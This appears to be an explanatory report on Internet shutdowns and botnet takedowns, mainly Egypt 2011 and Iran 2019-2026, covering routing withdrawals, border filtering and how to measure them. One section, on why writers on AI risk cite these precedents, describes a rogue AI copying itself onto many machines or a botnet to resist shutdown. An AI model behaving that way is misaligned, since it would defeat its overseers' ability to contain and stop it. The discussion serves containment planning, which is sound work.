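# Internet shutdowns and botnet takedowns as precedents for disabling digital infrastructure

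## What shutdowns and takedowns switch off

Internet shutdowns and takedowns provide evidence on whether anyone could switch off a harmful program running on many machines at once. They are the largest real attempts to switch off distributed computing against resistance. In an Internet shutdown, a government deliberately cuts Internet access for a country, a region or a group of users. Governments have taken whole national populations offline. In a takedown, police, courts or companies act together to disable a criminal network or the services it depends on. Police have acted against networks of several million hijacked devices.

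"Shutdown" is also used more loosely. A definition by the digital rights organisation Access Now, quoted by the Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA) research project, includes blocking messaging apps and slowing connections until they are nearly useless. Complete cuts matter more here because they are closer to an off switch.

A government that orders an internet shutdown wants to stop people from communicating, and it usually has legal power over the companies that run the equipment. Police who attempt a botnet takedown want to stop software that runs on strangers' machines, many of them abroad. But both have to work through the same network, and its structure explains much of what each can achieve.

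### How a packet crosses the Internet

Data crosses the Internet in packets, small blocks that each carry the numerical address of their destination machine. The Internet consists of autonomous systems, which are networks each controlled by one organisation. Their operators decide how to exchange traffic with other networks, and no central exchange directs the packets. An Internet provider, a university or a cloud company may run one or several autonomous systems. According to *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly survey from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, there were about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026, of which only about 11,400 carried traffic for other networks. The others depend on these networks to reach the rest of the Internet.

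An autonomous system announces its addresses in prefixes, blocks of consecutive addresses that other networks treat as one unit. For example, the prefix 132.239.0.0/17 fixes the first 17 of an address's 32 bits and leaves the other 15 free, so it covers the 32,768 addresses from 132.239.0.0 to 132.239.127.255. APNIC counted about 1,050,000 prefixes under IPv4, the older of the two addressing schemes in use.

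Networks exchange these announcements through BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol. When a provider starts to announce a prefix, its routers send the announcement to the routers of adjacent networks. Each of those compares the new path with any it already holds for that prefix. If the new path is better, the router stores it and sends an announcement to its own neighbours with itself as the next hop. Withdrawals spread in much the same way. A router that receives a withdrawal for its preferred path shifts traffic to a path it has stored from another neighbour, or sends the withdrawal onward if it has none. So when every network that leads to a prefix withdraws it, the rest of the Internet stops sending traffic there, although nobody has cut a cable or turned off a computer.

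Withdrawing a network's routes stops only incoming traffic. As Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, the network may still be able to send packets out. This hardly matters to people, because nearly everything they do online needs a reply, but it does matter for a program that sends packets to random addresses and needs no reply.

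Filtering is the other way to cut access in software. A router or firewall drops packets that match a rule, such as a destination address or a protocol, while the prefixes stay announced, so the network looks healthy to anyone who checks only routing data. Filtering also allows finer choices than withdrawing routes. For example, an operator can block everything except an allowlist of users, sites or services. A state could also unplug the equipment, but Dainotti and colleagues note that this typically requires someone on site and that the equipment may be spread over a wide area.

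The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, through a hierarchy of servers with 13 root servers at the top. Twelve organisations run these, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world, according to Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research institute RAND. *Systemization of Pluggable Transports for Censorship Resistance* (2014) lists three ways a censor can interfere with lookups: forging the answer, returning a non-existent address, or blocking any answer. Police can get a similar effect by seizing a domain name and pointing it at their own server. These methods leave the route to the original server intact, and a program that already has the numerical address doesn't need to look it up. Many servers also keep local copies of the records, so Vermeer expects that if every root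 server stopped working, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail.

National shutdowns are feasible because a country's links to the outside often run through very few operators. *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2021) examines 75 countries that rely mainly on transit networks, which carry other networks' traffic for a fee. It uses routing data from March 2020 to estimate the share of each country's addresses that received traffic through a given transit network, giving less weight to networks more than one step from the destination. The top network scored 35% in the median country, above 40% in 34 countries and 96% in Cuba, but below 20% in Bangladesh and Turkey. In 26 of the countries, a state owned at least one of the five most influential networks. The sample excludes countries whose networks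 exchange a lot of traffic directly with foreign ones, and those countries are probably harder to isolate.

The physical routes can be just as concentrated. Dainotti and colleagues report that in 2011 most or all of Egypt's submarine cable circuits led to a single exchange building in Cairo. The effects of a fire there in July 2025 appeared in data from every routing monitor that APNIC used. The Internet as a whole has no equivalent building. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, and considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything on any useful timescale.

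### What a botnet is made of

A botnet is a set of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely without their owners' knowledge. The software may arrive through a deceptive e-mail, or from another infected machine that scans the Internet for devices with a known weakness. Once installed, it typically uses a domain name or numerical address in its own code to contact a command server, a computer from which the botnet's operator sends instructions. Some botnets have no fixed command server and instead pass orders from one infected machine to the next. Thousands or millions of machines then carry out each order together. They may send spam, click on adverts for money or flood a website with traffic until it fails, which is called a denial-of-service attack. *Zero Botnets* (2022) also lists ransomware, market manipulation and the upvoting of propaganda.

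The U.S. Justice Department reported in *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) that four botnets contained more than three million devices, most of them everyday objects such as video recorders, webcams and home routers. The operators sold access to other criminals. Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to one of the botnets, Aisuru. Some attacks by the four botnets reached a record of about 30 terabits per second.

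Botnet operators commonly rent their command servers from hosting companies, which supply a machine or a virtual share of one, some Internet addresses and a connection. An ordinary host will generally drop a customer after a well-founded complaint, but a bulletproof host knowingly rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints and legal requests. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, notes that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers they have leased or stolen from legitimate providers, who may not know about it. Criminal and innocent customers then share the same networks.

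### Connection, control and machines

An intervention can switch off the connection between machines, the control over them, or the machines themselves. An internet shutdown cuts the connection, but the computers inside the country keep running and may well still reach one another. Seizing a botnet's command server removes control, but the infected machines stay online and infected, and they will respond again if the operator finds another channel to them. The warrants in the Justice Department's March 2026 operation covered domain names, virtual servers and similar infrastructure, but not the three million infected recorders and routers. Stopping those devices would mean powering down each one or removing its malware, either through the owners or remotely.

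Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011 seems to have temporarily stopped malicious software that depended on outside instructions, but it only reduced the traffic from software that didn't. Dainotti and colleagues studied data from a network telescope, a large block of mostly unused addresses where nearly all arriving traffic is unsolicited and much of it comes from malicious software. On 31 January, while Egypt was offline, thousands of machines around the world began a coordinated scan that looked like the work of a botnet. Infected Egyptian machines joined in only after the country's routes came back, probably because they had lost contact with their controllers, though this is inferred from the timing. The Conficker worm, which scans at random without needing orders, kept sending packets from Egypt throughout the shutdown. They arrived in smaller numbers, partly from networks that could still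 send but no longer receive.

Writers on AI risk cite shutdowns and takedowns as precedents because, in some of their scenarios, a rogue AI (one acting outside the control of its developers and users) could copy itself onto many machines and use the Internet to coordinate the copies. Vermeer therefore examined a global Internet shutdown as an emergency measure, and concluded that even a successful one would contain such a system without eradicating it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that lifting the containment too early would restore the original situation. The difficulty of neutralising an AI depends on where its copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down an AI as relatively straightforward in technical terms if it is confined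 to data centres, and as much more difficult if it is spread across personal computers. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, the copies run on a botnet.

### Four measures

Speed, completeness, collateral damage and resurgence make it possible to compare operations as different as these.

The speed of a shutdown or takedown depends on preparation time, which is spent investigating, planning and getting authority, and execution time, which runs from the order to its effect. The Justice Department and its partners in Canada and Germany acted on the same day in March 2026, but only after an investigation, court authorisation and help from twenty companies and other organisations, along with Dutch and European police. A government that owns the main telecommunications company may need far less preparation. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the total time matters more than execution time alone.

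Completeness is the share of the target that stops working, and the figure depends heavily on how it is measured. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* describes three methods. IODA checks every five minutes which routes networks are announcing. It probes about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes and records which blocks answer. Each minute, it also counts the distinct addresses whose stray packets reach a network telescope.

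These signals can disagree badly. During an outage in Libya in March 2011, Dainotti and colleagues found every route still in place while the traffic reaching their telescope collapsed, because the government was filtering. Routing data alone would have shown the country fully online. Iran's shutdown of January 2026 did not rely mainly on route withdrawal either. Responses to probes fell to about 3%, and IODA could not tell whether the remaining responses came from users on an allowlist or were an artefact of the measurement. All three signals concern a country's link to the global Internet, so a country can appear almost entirely offline from abroad while its domestic network still works. Measurements of the same signal can also differ. The totals from APNIC's monitors varied by around 50,000 routes, and APNIC stresses that no authoritative version of the routing table exists.

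Botnets pose the same difficulty. A takedown can be measured by counting the command servers seized, the attacks that still happen, or the infected machines that still call in. To count those machines, defenders redirect them to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. An operation that seizes every command server but cleans no machines is complete by the first count, but it leaves the number of infected machines unchanged.

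Collateral damage is harm to people and services that were not the target, often because they share infrastructure with it. CISA warns against routinely blocking a bulletproof host's whole autonomous system, since criminals tend to spread their servers thinly over several systems and the block may also stop legitimate traffic. The harm can also cross borders. *Few Throats to Choke* (Acharya, Chakravarty and Gosain, 2018) found that filtering in China and India affected many users in other countries whose traffic passed through networks there.

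Resurgence is the return of a disabled network or service, measured by the time elapsed and the share of its former size it has regained. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites earlier research in which most botnet takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks, and adds that operators who escape prosecution may rebuild in a form that is harder to take down. Bulletproof hosts can return faster because, according to CISA, they can obtain a new autonomous system number within two to five business days and move their addresses to it. Any filter that relies on the old number then no longer works.

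National shutdowns need a different measure from resurgence, because the government controls when service returns, and the date mainly shows when it chose to relent. The equivalent measure is circumvention, meaning how many people get through during the shutdown and how soon. Digital rights groups cited by IODA reported that Iranians got around a shutdown in June 2025 with tools built for censored networks and with virtual private networks, which carry a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer elsewhere. Such tools need at least one working path out of the country, so a more complete shutdown leaves less room for circumvention.

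## Withdrawing a country's routes: Egypt in 2011

Late on 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered the country's Internet providers to disconnect. The opposition had planned huge demonstrations for the next day. About 23 million of Egypt's 80 million people used the Internet. The shutdown worked mainly through route withdrawal. Because withdrawals spread to networks worldwide, researchers could later reconstruct the night almost minute by minute.

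### The night of 27 January

Dainotti and colleagues combined three kinds of data. Public archives of routing messages showed when prefixes disappeared. They counted a prefix as gone only if every network that supplied the archives had lost it for the rest of the blackout, and they dated the loss to the earliest withdrawal. A network telescope at the University of California San Diego, covering 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses, recorded stray packets from Egypt. Active probes could show which addresses remained reachable, but they could not time the shutdown because one probing project needed about three days for a full round.

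At 20:00 GMT (22:00 in Cairo), 2,928 Egyptian IPv4 prefixes were visible. The first noticeable loss came at 20:24, when 15 prefixes from a single provider disappeared, and the losses grew to 236 over the next two hours. The main withdrawal began at 22:12 and removed roughly 2,500 prefixes within 20 minutes. Traffic from Egypt to the telescope collapsed at about 22:32. By 23:30 only 176 prefixes were left, a loss of 94%.

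Other observers got somewhat different totals. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *Watching Egypt disappear from the Internet* that the number of networks fell 89%, from 2,903 to 327. RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, tracked 3,089 prefixes in its *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* and warned that its list might include some that did not belong on it. The exact figure depends on which prefixes count as Egyptian, but roughly nine-tenths of them disappeared. The share of users cut off may have differed from this share of routes, because some prefixes cover far more addresses than others.

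### What stayed up, and the return

One provider, the Noor Group, kept all 83 of its prefixes for several days. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange and large banks, according to Scientific American's *How Was Egypt's Internet Access Shut Off?*, an interview from that week with Jim Cowie of the network monitoring company Renesys. Cowie could not tell whether the government had agreed to spare Noor or whether Noor had ignored an order. All 83 prefixes disappeared almost simultaneously at 20:46 GMT on 31 January, and the telescope stopped receiving Noor's stray traffic at the same time.

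The largest provider, which was state-owned, also kept a small set of prefixes, including some it had not announced in the preceding months. Probes sent from Italy on 1 February got replies from at least three of them. Egypt's few routes under IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, stayed up throughout. Dainotti and colleagues think the operators probably overlooked them. The omission mattered little because almost nobody used IPv6 then, but it left a complete second path open.

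Most of the equipment inside Egypt kept running, but Glanz and Markoff (2011) report that the working servers and cables were of little use because domestic services relied on mail servers, data centres and domain name servers abroad. Their New York Times article, *Egypt Leaders Found ‘Off’ Switch for Internet*, is based largely on interviews with Egyptian engineers. The American University in Cairo could still update its website, which ran on a server in Egypt, and at least some people could open it.

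Accounts differ on how well Egyptian providers could still reach one another. HuffPost's *Data Casts Doubt on Glanz and Markoff's Egypt Kill Switch Theory* argues that users were confined to more than 50 separate networks that could not see each other. But Mohamed (2011), writing on a mailing list for network operators, reported that domestic BGP sessions all stayed up. The owner of a small provider outside Cairo also told Glanz and Markoff that he had found domestic fibre lines open. He thought of linking servers through an old chat system, but he had no copy of the software and could not download one. He got back online by Monday evening, the fourth day of the shutdown, with $7,000 of satellite equipment.

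The routes returned about as fast as they had gone. The first came back at 09:29 GMT on 2 February, about five and a half days after the main withdrawal, and by 09:56 more than 2,500 prefixes were in routing tables around the world. Telescope traffic was near its earlier level by 10:00. Before the return, Cowie told Scientific American that nobody had ever restarted a country's Internet at this scale, but he expected it to come back much as it had been because the contracts between providers were still in place. The equipment was also intact. Undoing a withdrawal takes only another change to the routers' settings, and everything that ran on the network before, including infected machines, can then resume.

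### Infected machines behind withdrawn routes

While Egypt was offline, random scans from Egyptian machines infected with the Conficker worm still reached the network telescope. Dainotti and colleagues recognised the worm's packets by their size and destination port. But infected Egyptian machines that relied on commands from a botnet did not join a coordinated scan until the routes returned.

Dainotti, King and colleagues, in *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet*, identified the botnet behind the scan as Sality, whose machines pass information to each other without a central server. Sality scanned the whole IPv4 address space for servers that handle Internet phone calls. The scan began at 21:07 GMT on 31 January, lasted 12 days and came from about three million addresses. Egyptian machines missed roughly the first 36 hours. All the machines followed the same sequence of targets,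 arranged so that any small network would receive only a few probes a day. Machines choosing targets at random could not have followed such a sequence, so someone must have been coordinating them.

Conficker's packets could still leave Egypt because a router forwards a packet according to its destination and normally doesn't check whether a route exists back to the sender. The withdrawals didn't affect routes to the telescope, which every foreign network still had. Many networks also use a default route, which sends any packet without a more specific route to a larger provider, so an Egyptian network with a working default route could still send packets out of the country.

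A computer infected with Sality, unlike one infected with Conficker, has to receive data before it can scan. Other infected computers send it the web addresses of additional programs, which it then downloads, and a download needs traffic in both directions. Sality is harder to dismantle because it has no central server, but it still could not send new instructions from abroad to machines that packets from abroad could not reach.

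The timing is strong evidence that withdrawing routes can cut machines off from a foreign controller, but the effect also depends on what instructions the machines already have. If the Egyptian machines had received the scanning program and a start date before 27 January, they could presumably have scanned while the routes were withdrawn, as the Conficker machines did.

Not every withdrawn network kept its outward path. Noor's stray traffic ended exactly when its routes did, so the cut seems to have worked in both directions there. Where the path stayed open, it was of limited use to Conficker, because the worm's probes are requests to open a connection, and no connection can open without a reply. Flooding a website with packets requires no reply, so a machine that already knew its target could have continued that kind of attack while its own network appeared to be offline.

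### Libya's move to filtering

Libya's government, facing its own uprising a few weeks later, first withdrew routes and then switched to filtering, which can drop packets in both directions. On the evening of 18 February, traffic from Libya to the telescope dropped for about an hour and a half while every route stayed up, which Dainotti and colleagues interpret as a test of a firewall. Later that night, 12 of the country's 13 prefixes, all announced by the state telecommunications company, disappeared within minutes. The same routes went down again the next night and returned after about an hour, but traffic stayed low until morning. The operators probably used that hour to set up a filter. In the third outage, which began on 3 March and lasted nearly four days, they used filtering alone.

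A little traffic from a few address blocks still got out in March, which suggests that the government wanted to keep some sites connected. Withdrawing routes can spare chosen users only if they have their own prefix, as Noor's customers did. During the February outages, traffic from Libyan customers of a foreign satellite company also collapsed although the company's routes stayed up, possibly because the government jammed the signal.

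In *Libya employs different Internet denial strategy than Egypt*, Cowie described the Libyan Internet as in "warm standby mode" and called Egypt's cut a technically unsophisticated act of desperation. He thought the cut showed the world that the Egyptian government had run out of options. Iran later came to rely on filtering as well.

### Why a few orders were enough

The Egyptian government needed only a handful of companies to comply. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported that four providers carried all the traffic into and out of the country, with many smaller firms reselling their service. "All" was a slight exaggeration, since Noor stayed connected. The providers' licences required them to shut down if the government ordered it. A person with knowledge of the industry told Glanz and Markoff that even major providers had less than an hour's notice.

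Cowie guessed that officials telephoned each licence-holder and that engineers then changed one or two lines in their routers' settings, which would take effect in about 30 seconds. Renesys had seen the main providers drop out about three minutes apart on average, which would fit a series of calls. Dainotti and colleagues caution that the order in which routes vanished may not match the order of the decisions, because routers sometimes delay their messages and their clocks may not be synchronized.

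Glanz and Markoff put more weight on the state's control of the physical lines. State-owned Telecom Egypt owned virtually all the country's fibre, and the links of five major network companies met in the main Cairo exchange building, on Ramses Street. In their account, technicians cut the international traffic at such points, and providers also received individual orders. HuffPost objects that the providers went down separately. It adds that Noor leased its capacity from larger providers, so it should have gone down with them if someone had simply cut the lines.

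The evidence fits government orders to individual companies better than a single switch, but the ability to cut service through Telecom Egypt's lines mattered as a threat. Two anonymous sources told Glanz and Markoff that Vodafone was extremely reluctant to comply, and that the government warned it would use those lines to cut Vodafone off if it refused, which would take much longer to reverse.

The fire in the Ramses Street building on 7 July 2025 gave a rough idea of what losing that one site does. According to Masaar's *Analysis of the Ramses Central Fire Impact*, traffic fell by as much as 71% on Vodafone's network, 70% on Orange's and 81% on Etisalat's. Telecom Egypt's network suffered much less, and total national traffic never fell by more than 27%. The monitoring group NetBlocks, cited in Egyptian Streets' *Internet, Phones Disrupted After Central Cairo Fire* (2025), put national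 connectivity at 62% of normal. The comparison with 2011 is loose, because the network had changed greatly since then and the fire did not destroy the whole building. Still, the 2011 orders removed far more of the country's connectivity than the fire did. Reversing them took minutes, whereas Etisalat's traffic was still 43% below normal more than 17 hours after the fire began.

After Egypt's shutdown and a later one in Syria, Renesys tried to estimate how easily other countries could be cut off. It counted the domestic providers in each country with direct connections to foreign ones. Broadband Traffic Management (2012), an industry blog, quotes the resulting groups:

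| Providers with direct foreign connections | Renesys's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Severe risk of disconnection |
| Fewer than 10 | Probably some significant risk |
| More than 10 but fewer than about 40 | Fairly low risk |
| More than 40 | Likely to be extremely resistant |

Sixty-one countries were at severe risk of an internet blackout, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *Internet Blackout*. In a talk the next year, Cowie (2013) gave Cuba, Libya, Syria, Myanmar and North Korea as examples. The Renesys text republished in Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen in Your Country?* puts about 32 countries, including the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, in the most resistant group.

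The number of providers is a proxy for how many organisations a government would have to coerce. It doesn't account for their relative size, whether the state owns them, or what the law allows. Cowie expected American providers to respond to a shutdown request by consulting their lawyers and going to court, since the government had no standing authority to order one.

In *Borders and Gateways*, Leyba, Edwards and colleagues (2019) developed a measure that takes size into account. They simulated the likely path between every pair of autonomous systems, then ranked each country's border networks (those directly connected to a foreign network) by the share of the country's cross-border paths each carries. A country's score is 1/*j*, where *j* is the smallest number of border networks that together carry more than 90% of those paths. A country where two networks are enough scores 0.5, and one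 that needs fifty scores 0.02. Over ten years, most countries' scores rose or stayed level, even though the Internet grew enormously. So building more infrastructure does not in itself make a country harder to cut off.

This measure gives a path to a small university the same weight as a path to a provider with millions of subscribers. The estimates by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues avoid this weakness by counting addresses.

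Ownership seems to matter as well as concentration. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compared 219 government shutdowns with 714 outages that no government ordered, across 155 countries and four years. Control of a country's address space was an important predictor of shutdowns. They were significantly more common where state-owned providers announced over half the domestic addresses, according to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. Unordered outages showed no such pattern. The finding fits Egypt, where a state company owned the lines its competitors needed, but it doesn't prove that ownership makes governments more willing to order shutdowns, because countries with shutdowns also tend to be more authoritarian.

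### The effect on the protests

The protests grew during the shutdown and continued after service returned, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Some researchers think the shutdown made things worse for him. Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student in political science at Yale, argued this in a paper that Slee (2011) summarises. In Hassanpour's model, a few people protest regardless of what others do, and everyone else joins once enough of the people they are connected to have joined. Changing who communicates with whom can therefore change how far a protest spreads.

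Gizmodo Australia quotes some of Hassanpour's reasons for thinking the disruption increased the unrest. He says it affected people who had taken no interest in politics until then, and forced people to communicate face to face, which put more of them on the streets. Gerbaudo, who studies digital culture at King's College London, also argues that the blackout did not stop the mobilisation, as the regime had hoped it would.

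It is hard to know how much of the growth the shutdown caused. The opposition had planned the demonstrations of 28 January before the cut, so a large turnout was likely anyway, and the government shut down mobile phone service at the same time. Comparing many countries does not easily solve the problem. Bischof and colleagues found that governments are much more likely to order shutdowns on days of protests, elections and coups, so shutdowns and unrest would coincide even if neither affected the other.

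Cowie thought the cut had, if anything, inflamed the protests and would cost Egypt untold millions of dollars, but he expected some autocrats to decide that Mubarak had merely acted too late. Egypt's experience doesn't rule that out, but cutting more than 90% of the country's routes in an evening was not enough to stop a movement that was already under way and whose members could meet in person.

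## Filtering traffic at the border: Iran from 2019 to 2026

Between November 2019 and February 2026, Iran's government imposed five national shutdowns, three during mass protests and two during wars. At first it withdrew some of its routes, a partial version of what Egypt had done. By the last shutdown, it left the routes announced and used a filter at the border to discard traffic. By 2026 it could keep almost the whole population off the global Internet for three months while officials and other chosen users stayed connected.

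### Two gateways and a domestic network

Nearly all traffic between Iran and other countries passes through the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), a state company that domestic providers depend on for their links abroad. The other main gateway belongs to the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM), which set up Iran's first Internet connection in the 1990s and mainly serves universities. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), an analysis for the network monitoring company Kentik, describes IPM's link as technically independent of TIC's, although the government censors and monitors it too.

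Because Iran has so few gateways, its government can shut down the Internet with very few orders. Egypt's officials had to instruct several providers, and one of them stayed online for days. In January 2026, Iran's Supreme National Security Council sent its directive to TIC, according to Filterwatch, a project that documents Internet censorship in Iran.

The government has also built a domestic network, the National Information Network, which is meant to keep working without a connection to the outside world. In 2012, Madory and the Iran researcher Collin Anderson mapped an early version from servers inside the country. They found Iranian networks exchanging traffic using addresses that begin with 10, which Internet standards reserve for private use. Routers on the public Internet don't carry traffic to these addresses, so nobody abroad can open a connection to a machine that has only a private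 address.

Banking sites, ride-hailing and state-approved messaging services now run on this network. A government with domestic substitutes, which Egypt lacked, loses less by cutting the foreign links, so it can keep them cut for longer.

### From withdrawn routes to a national filter

During protests over fuel prices in 2019, Iranians were almost completely offline from the evening of 16 November to the morning of 21 November. IODA considers route withdrawal the main method. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) tracked the share of Iran's registered IPv4 prefixes that were visible in global routing data. This share is normally 80–88%, because Iranian networks hold some prefixes in reserve or use them only within Iran. It was still about 85% on 17 November, after the shutdown had begun, so route withdrawal can't have been the only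 method. It fell to 62% by 20 November and 55% a day later.

So providers seem to have blocked traffic by other means at first, and most of the prefixes never disappeared. IODA also found that providers used different methods at quite different times. Most people could still use the domestic network.

The government imposed a more limited shutdown in September 2022, when protests followed the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman. For about two weeks it cut off mobile networks at night, for a total of around 100 hours, but left fixed lines running. Fixed-line traffic rose during the cuts, presumably because some people switched connections. Madory, who had studied these "internet curfews" with the digital rights group Access Now, thinks their purpose is to reduce the drawbacks of a shutdown for the authorities, which makes officials more willing to order one.

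In June 2025, during a war with Israel, Iran blocked traffic nationwide without withdrawing routes. Digital rights researchers called it a "stealth blackout" because anyone who monitored only routing data would have missed it. TIC's gateway forged the answers to domain lookups, inspected the contents of packets and let through only certain protocols. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) puts the fall in international traffic at about 90%.

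A team that included researchers at Paderborn University happened to be testing Iranian censorship at the time, using a rented server inside the country. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, by Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, reports what happened when the team requested 9,000 popular domains under several protocols. In early June, about 15% of the domains failed under the older protocols and almost none failed under QUIC, a newer protocol for encrypted web traffic. After Israel attacked on 13 June, every QUIC request failed, as did 97% of domain lookups over TCP, which is less commonly used for lookups. Ordinary web requests still mostly worked.

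The team lost contact with its server on 18 June and regained it a week later, although the complete national blackout lasted only about two days. The filter still blocked QUIC afterwards. The data come from a single server, and other Iranian networks may have behaved differently. But the results suggest that the operators tightened the filter in steps and that outsiders could detect the preparations several days before a full shutdown.

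### 8 January 2026 by the clock

New protests over the cost of living began in late December 2025. The authorities first slowed or cut connections in particular districts, and there were also signs of wider filtering. *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) used data from Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for many sites. On the mobile operator Irancell, the share of web requests using HTTP/3, the version of the web protocol that runs over QUIC, fell from as much as 40% to 5% on 31 December.

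The protests then grew sharply, and the national shutdown came on 8 January. Tehran is three and a half hours ahead of UTC.

| UTC | Tehran | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:42 | 15:12 | TIC starts to withdraw IPv6 routes | Madory |
| 11:50 | 15:20 | Announced IPv6 address space falls by 98.5% | Belson |
| 13:30 | 17:00 | IPv6 traffic all but disappears | Belson |
| 16:30 | 20:00 | IPv4 traffic starts to collapse | Madory |
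| 17:00 | 20:30 | Total traffic is down by nearly 90% | Belson |
| 18:45 | 22:15 | Traffic is effectively zero | Belson |
| 19:00 | 22:30 | TIC disconnects from several foreign transit providers | Madory |

IPv4 traffic took two and a quarter hours to collapse, whereas Egypt's main withdrawal, a less sophisticated method, had taken 20 minutes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared the number of machines visible from abroad on 7 and 16 January and found falls of 94–99% across state, commercial and mobile networks. This pattern fits a block at TIC's gateway better than separate action by each provider.

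Nearly all the IPv6 routes disappeared, but measurements rule out a nationwide withdrawal of IPv4 routes like Egypt's. IPv4 carried most of the traffic, with IPv6 accounting for less than 1% of the volume entering Iran in Kentik's data and about 12% of human-generated traffic in Cloudflare's. Overall traffic did not collapse until about five hours after the IPv6 withdrawals began.

Aceto and colleagues report from IODA's data that about 98% of the IPv4 address space stayed announced, while only about 3% of probes got an answer. If the government had withdrawn the IPv4 routes, both figures would have fallen sharply. TIC dropped some of its foreign connections only after the traffic had stopped, and its remaining links kept the routes announced.

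Filterwatch thinks the authorities removed IPv6 because their inspection equipment works better on IPv4. Nobody outside the government can confirm that motive, but the withdrawal did push all remaining traffic onto IPv4, where the authorities could filter it. Iran's operators began by closing IPv6, a second path that Egypt's operators had overlooked and left open. Cloudflare found it still closed in Iran in late May.

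### Why the routes stayed up

Keeping the routes up lets the state give chosen users access to the foreign internet. When an official in Tehran opens a foreign website, the request leaves through the gateway and the reply is addressed to the official's connection. Foreign networks can deliver that reply only if they have a route to the prefix that contains the address. A router at the gateway can then check the reply against an allowlist and let it in, while discarding a reply to the official's neighbour, even if both addresses are in the same prefix.

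If TIC had withdrawn the prefix, neither reply would have reached the gateway, and no allowlist could have helped the official.

Iran applied allowlists to both services and people. The general public could reach a few approved services, while approved people got unrestricted access, often through mobile lines known as "white SIM cards". Filterwatch reports that the state-aligned news outlets Fars and Tasnim posted on Telegram and X throughout the January blackout, and that a government adviser gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters. A news channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, resumed on 13 January; he had publicly condemned the protests earlier that day.

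Businesses could also apply for access. A pilot programme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce required traders to prove their identity in person, register a fixed Internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse their access. The gateway can match traffic to the fixed address, and the authorities can use that address to identify the trader.

Madory also noticed that traffic to TIC's own network began to rise and fall with the time of day from 13 January, although that network is not normally a major destination. He thinks TIC was relaying traffic for people or services on the allowlist.

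### A broken domestic network and a return in stages

Filterwatch reports that the January shutdown disrupted not only the foreign links but also the National Information Network, text messaging, mobile and landline telephones, and even the privileged SIM cards. IODA cites Project Ainita's view that the operators rushed the shutdown, since the domestic network and the privileged cards had both stayed up in June 2025. Filterwatch instead sees a deliberate decision to put control of information ahead of the economy.

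It is hard to tell which is right, because measurements from abroad can't show when the domestic network failed or how badly. The failure can't have been complete for the whole period, because Filterwatch also describes a messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure during the blackout and served at least hundreds of thousands of people. State media evidently kept some access as well.

A few details are consistent with a botched rollout. The government later forced out Irancell's chief executive, and industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had disagreed with officials about the technical methods. The authorities also repaired domestic services before reopening the foreign links, which suggests they wanted those services running.

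Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January. Newsrooms and selected businesses began to reconnect on the 16th. Domestic shopping and ride-hailing services were back by the 17th. Domestic platforms at first gave priority to verified and government-authenticated accounts. Google Search came back on the main mobile networks at about the same time, but Gmail remained blocked or unreliable. On 25 and 26 January, international traffic repeatedly came back and dropped out, probably because the operators were still adjusting the filter. Broader access returned on 27 January.

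By mid-February, IODA's signals were close to normal, but the traffic Cloudflare measured was at 59% of its pre-shutdown level and YouTube use had hardly recovered. A machine's reply to a probe from abroad shows only that some packets can cross the border. The machine's owner may still be unable to open most foreign sites.

Sources also disagree on how long the shutdown lasted, because access returned gradually. Aceto and colleagues count about ten days, up to the first signs of recovery on 18 January. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 17 days, and the Australian broadcaster SBS (2026) reports 20.

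### Three months behind the filter

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the government cut the country off again the same day. Cloudflare saw traffic drop sharply at about 07:00 UTC and then fall to well under 1% of its previous level. NetBlocks described the shutdown as the longest nationwide outage recorded in any country. This time a slow domestic network continued to offer basic services and state-controlled news and messaging.

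Service began to return on 26 May. Sources say the shutdown lasted 87 or 88 days, depending on whether they count both the first and the last day. Cloudflare has published both figures. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give 86 because they date the start to 1 March, when 99% of the Iranian machines in their data had stopped responding.

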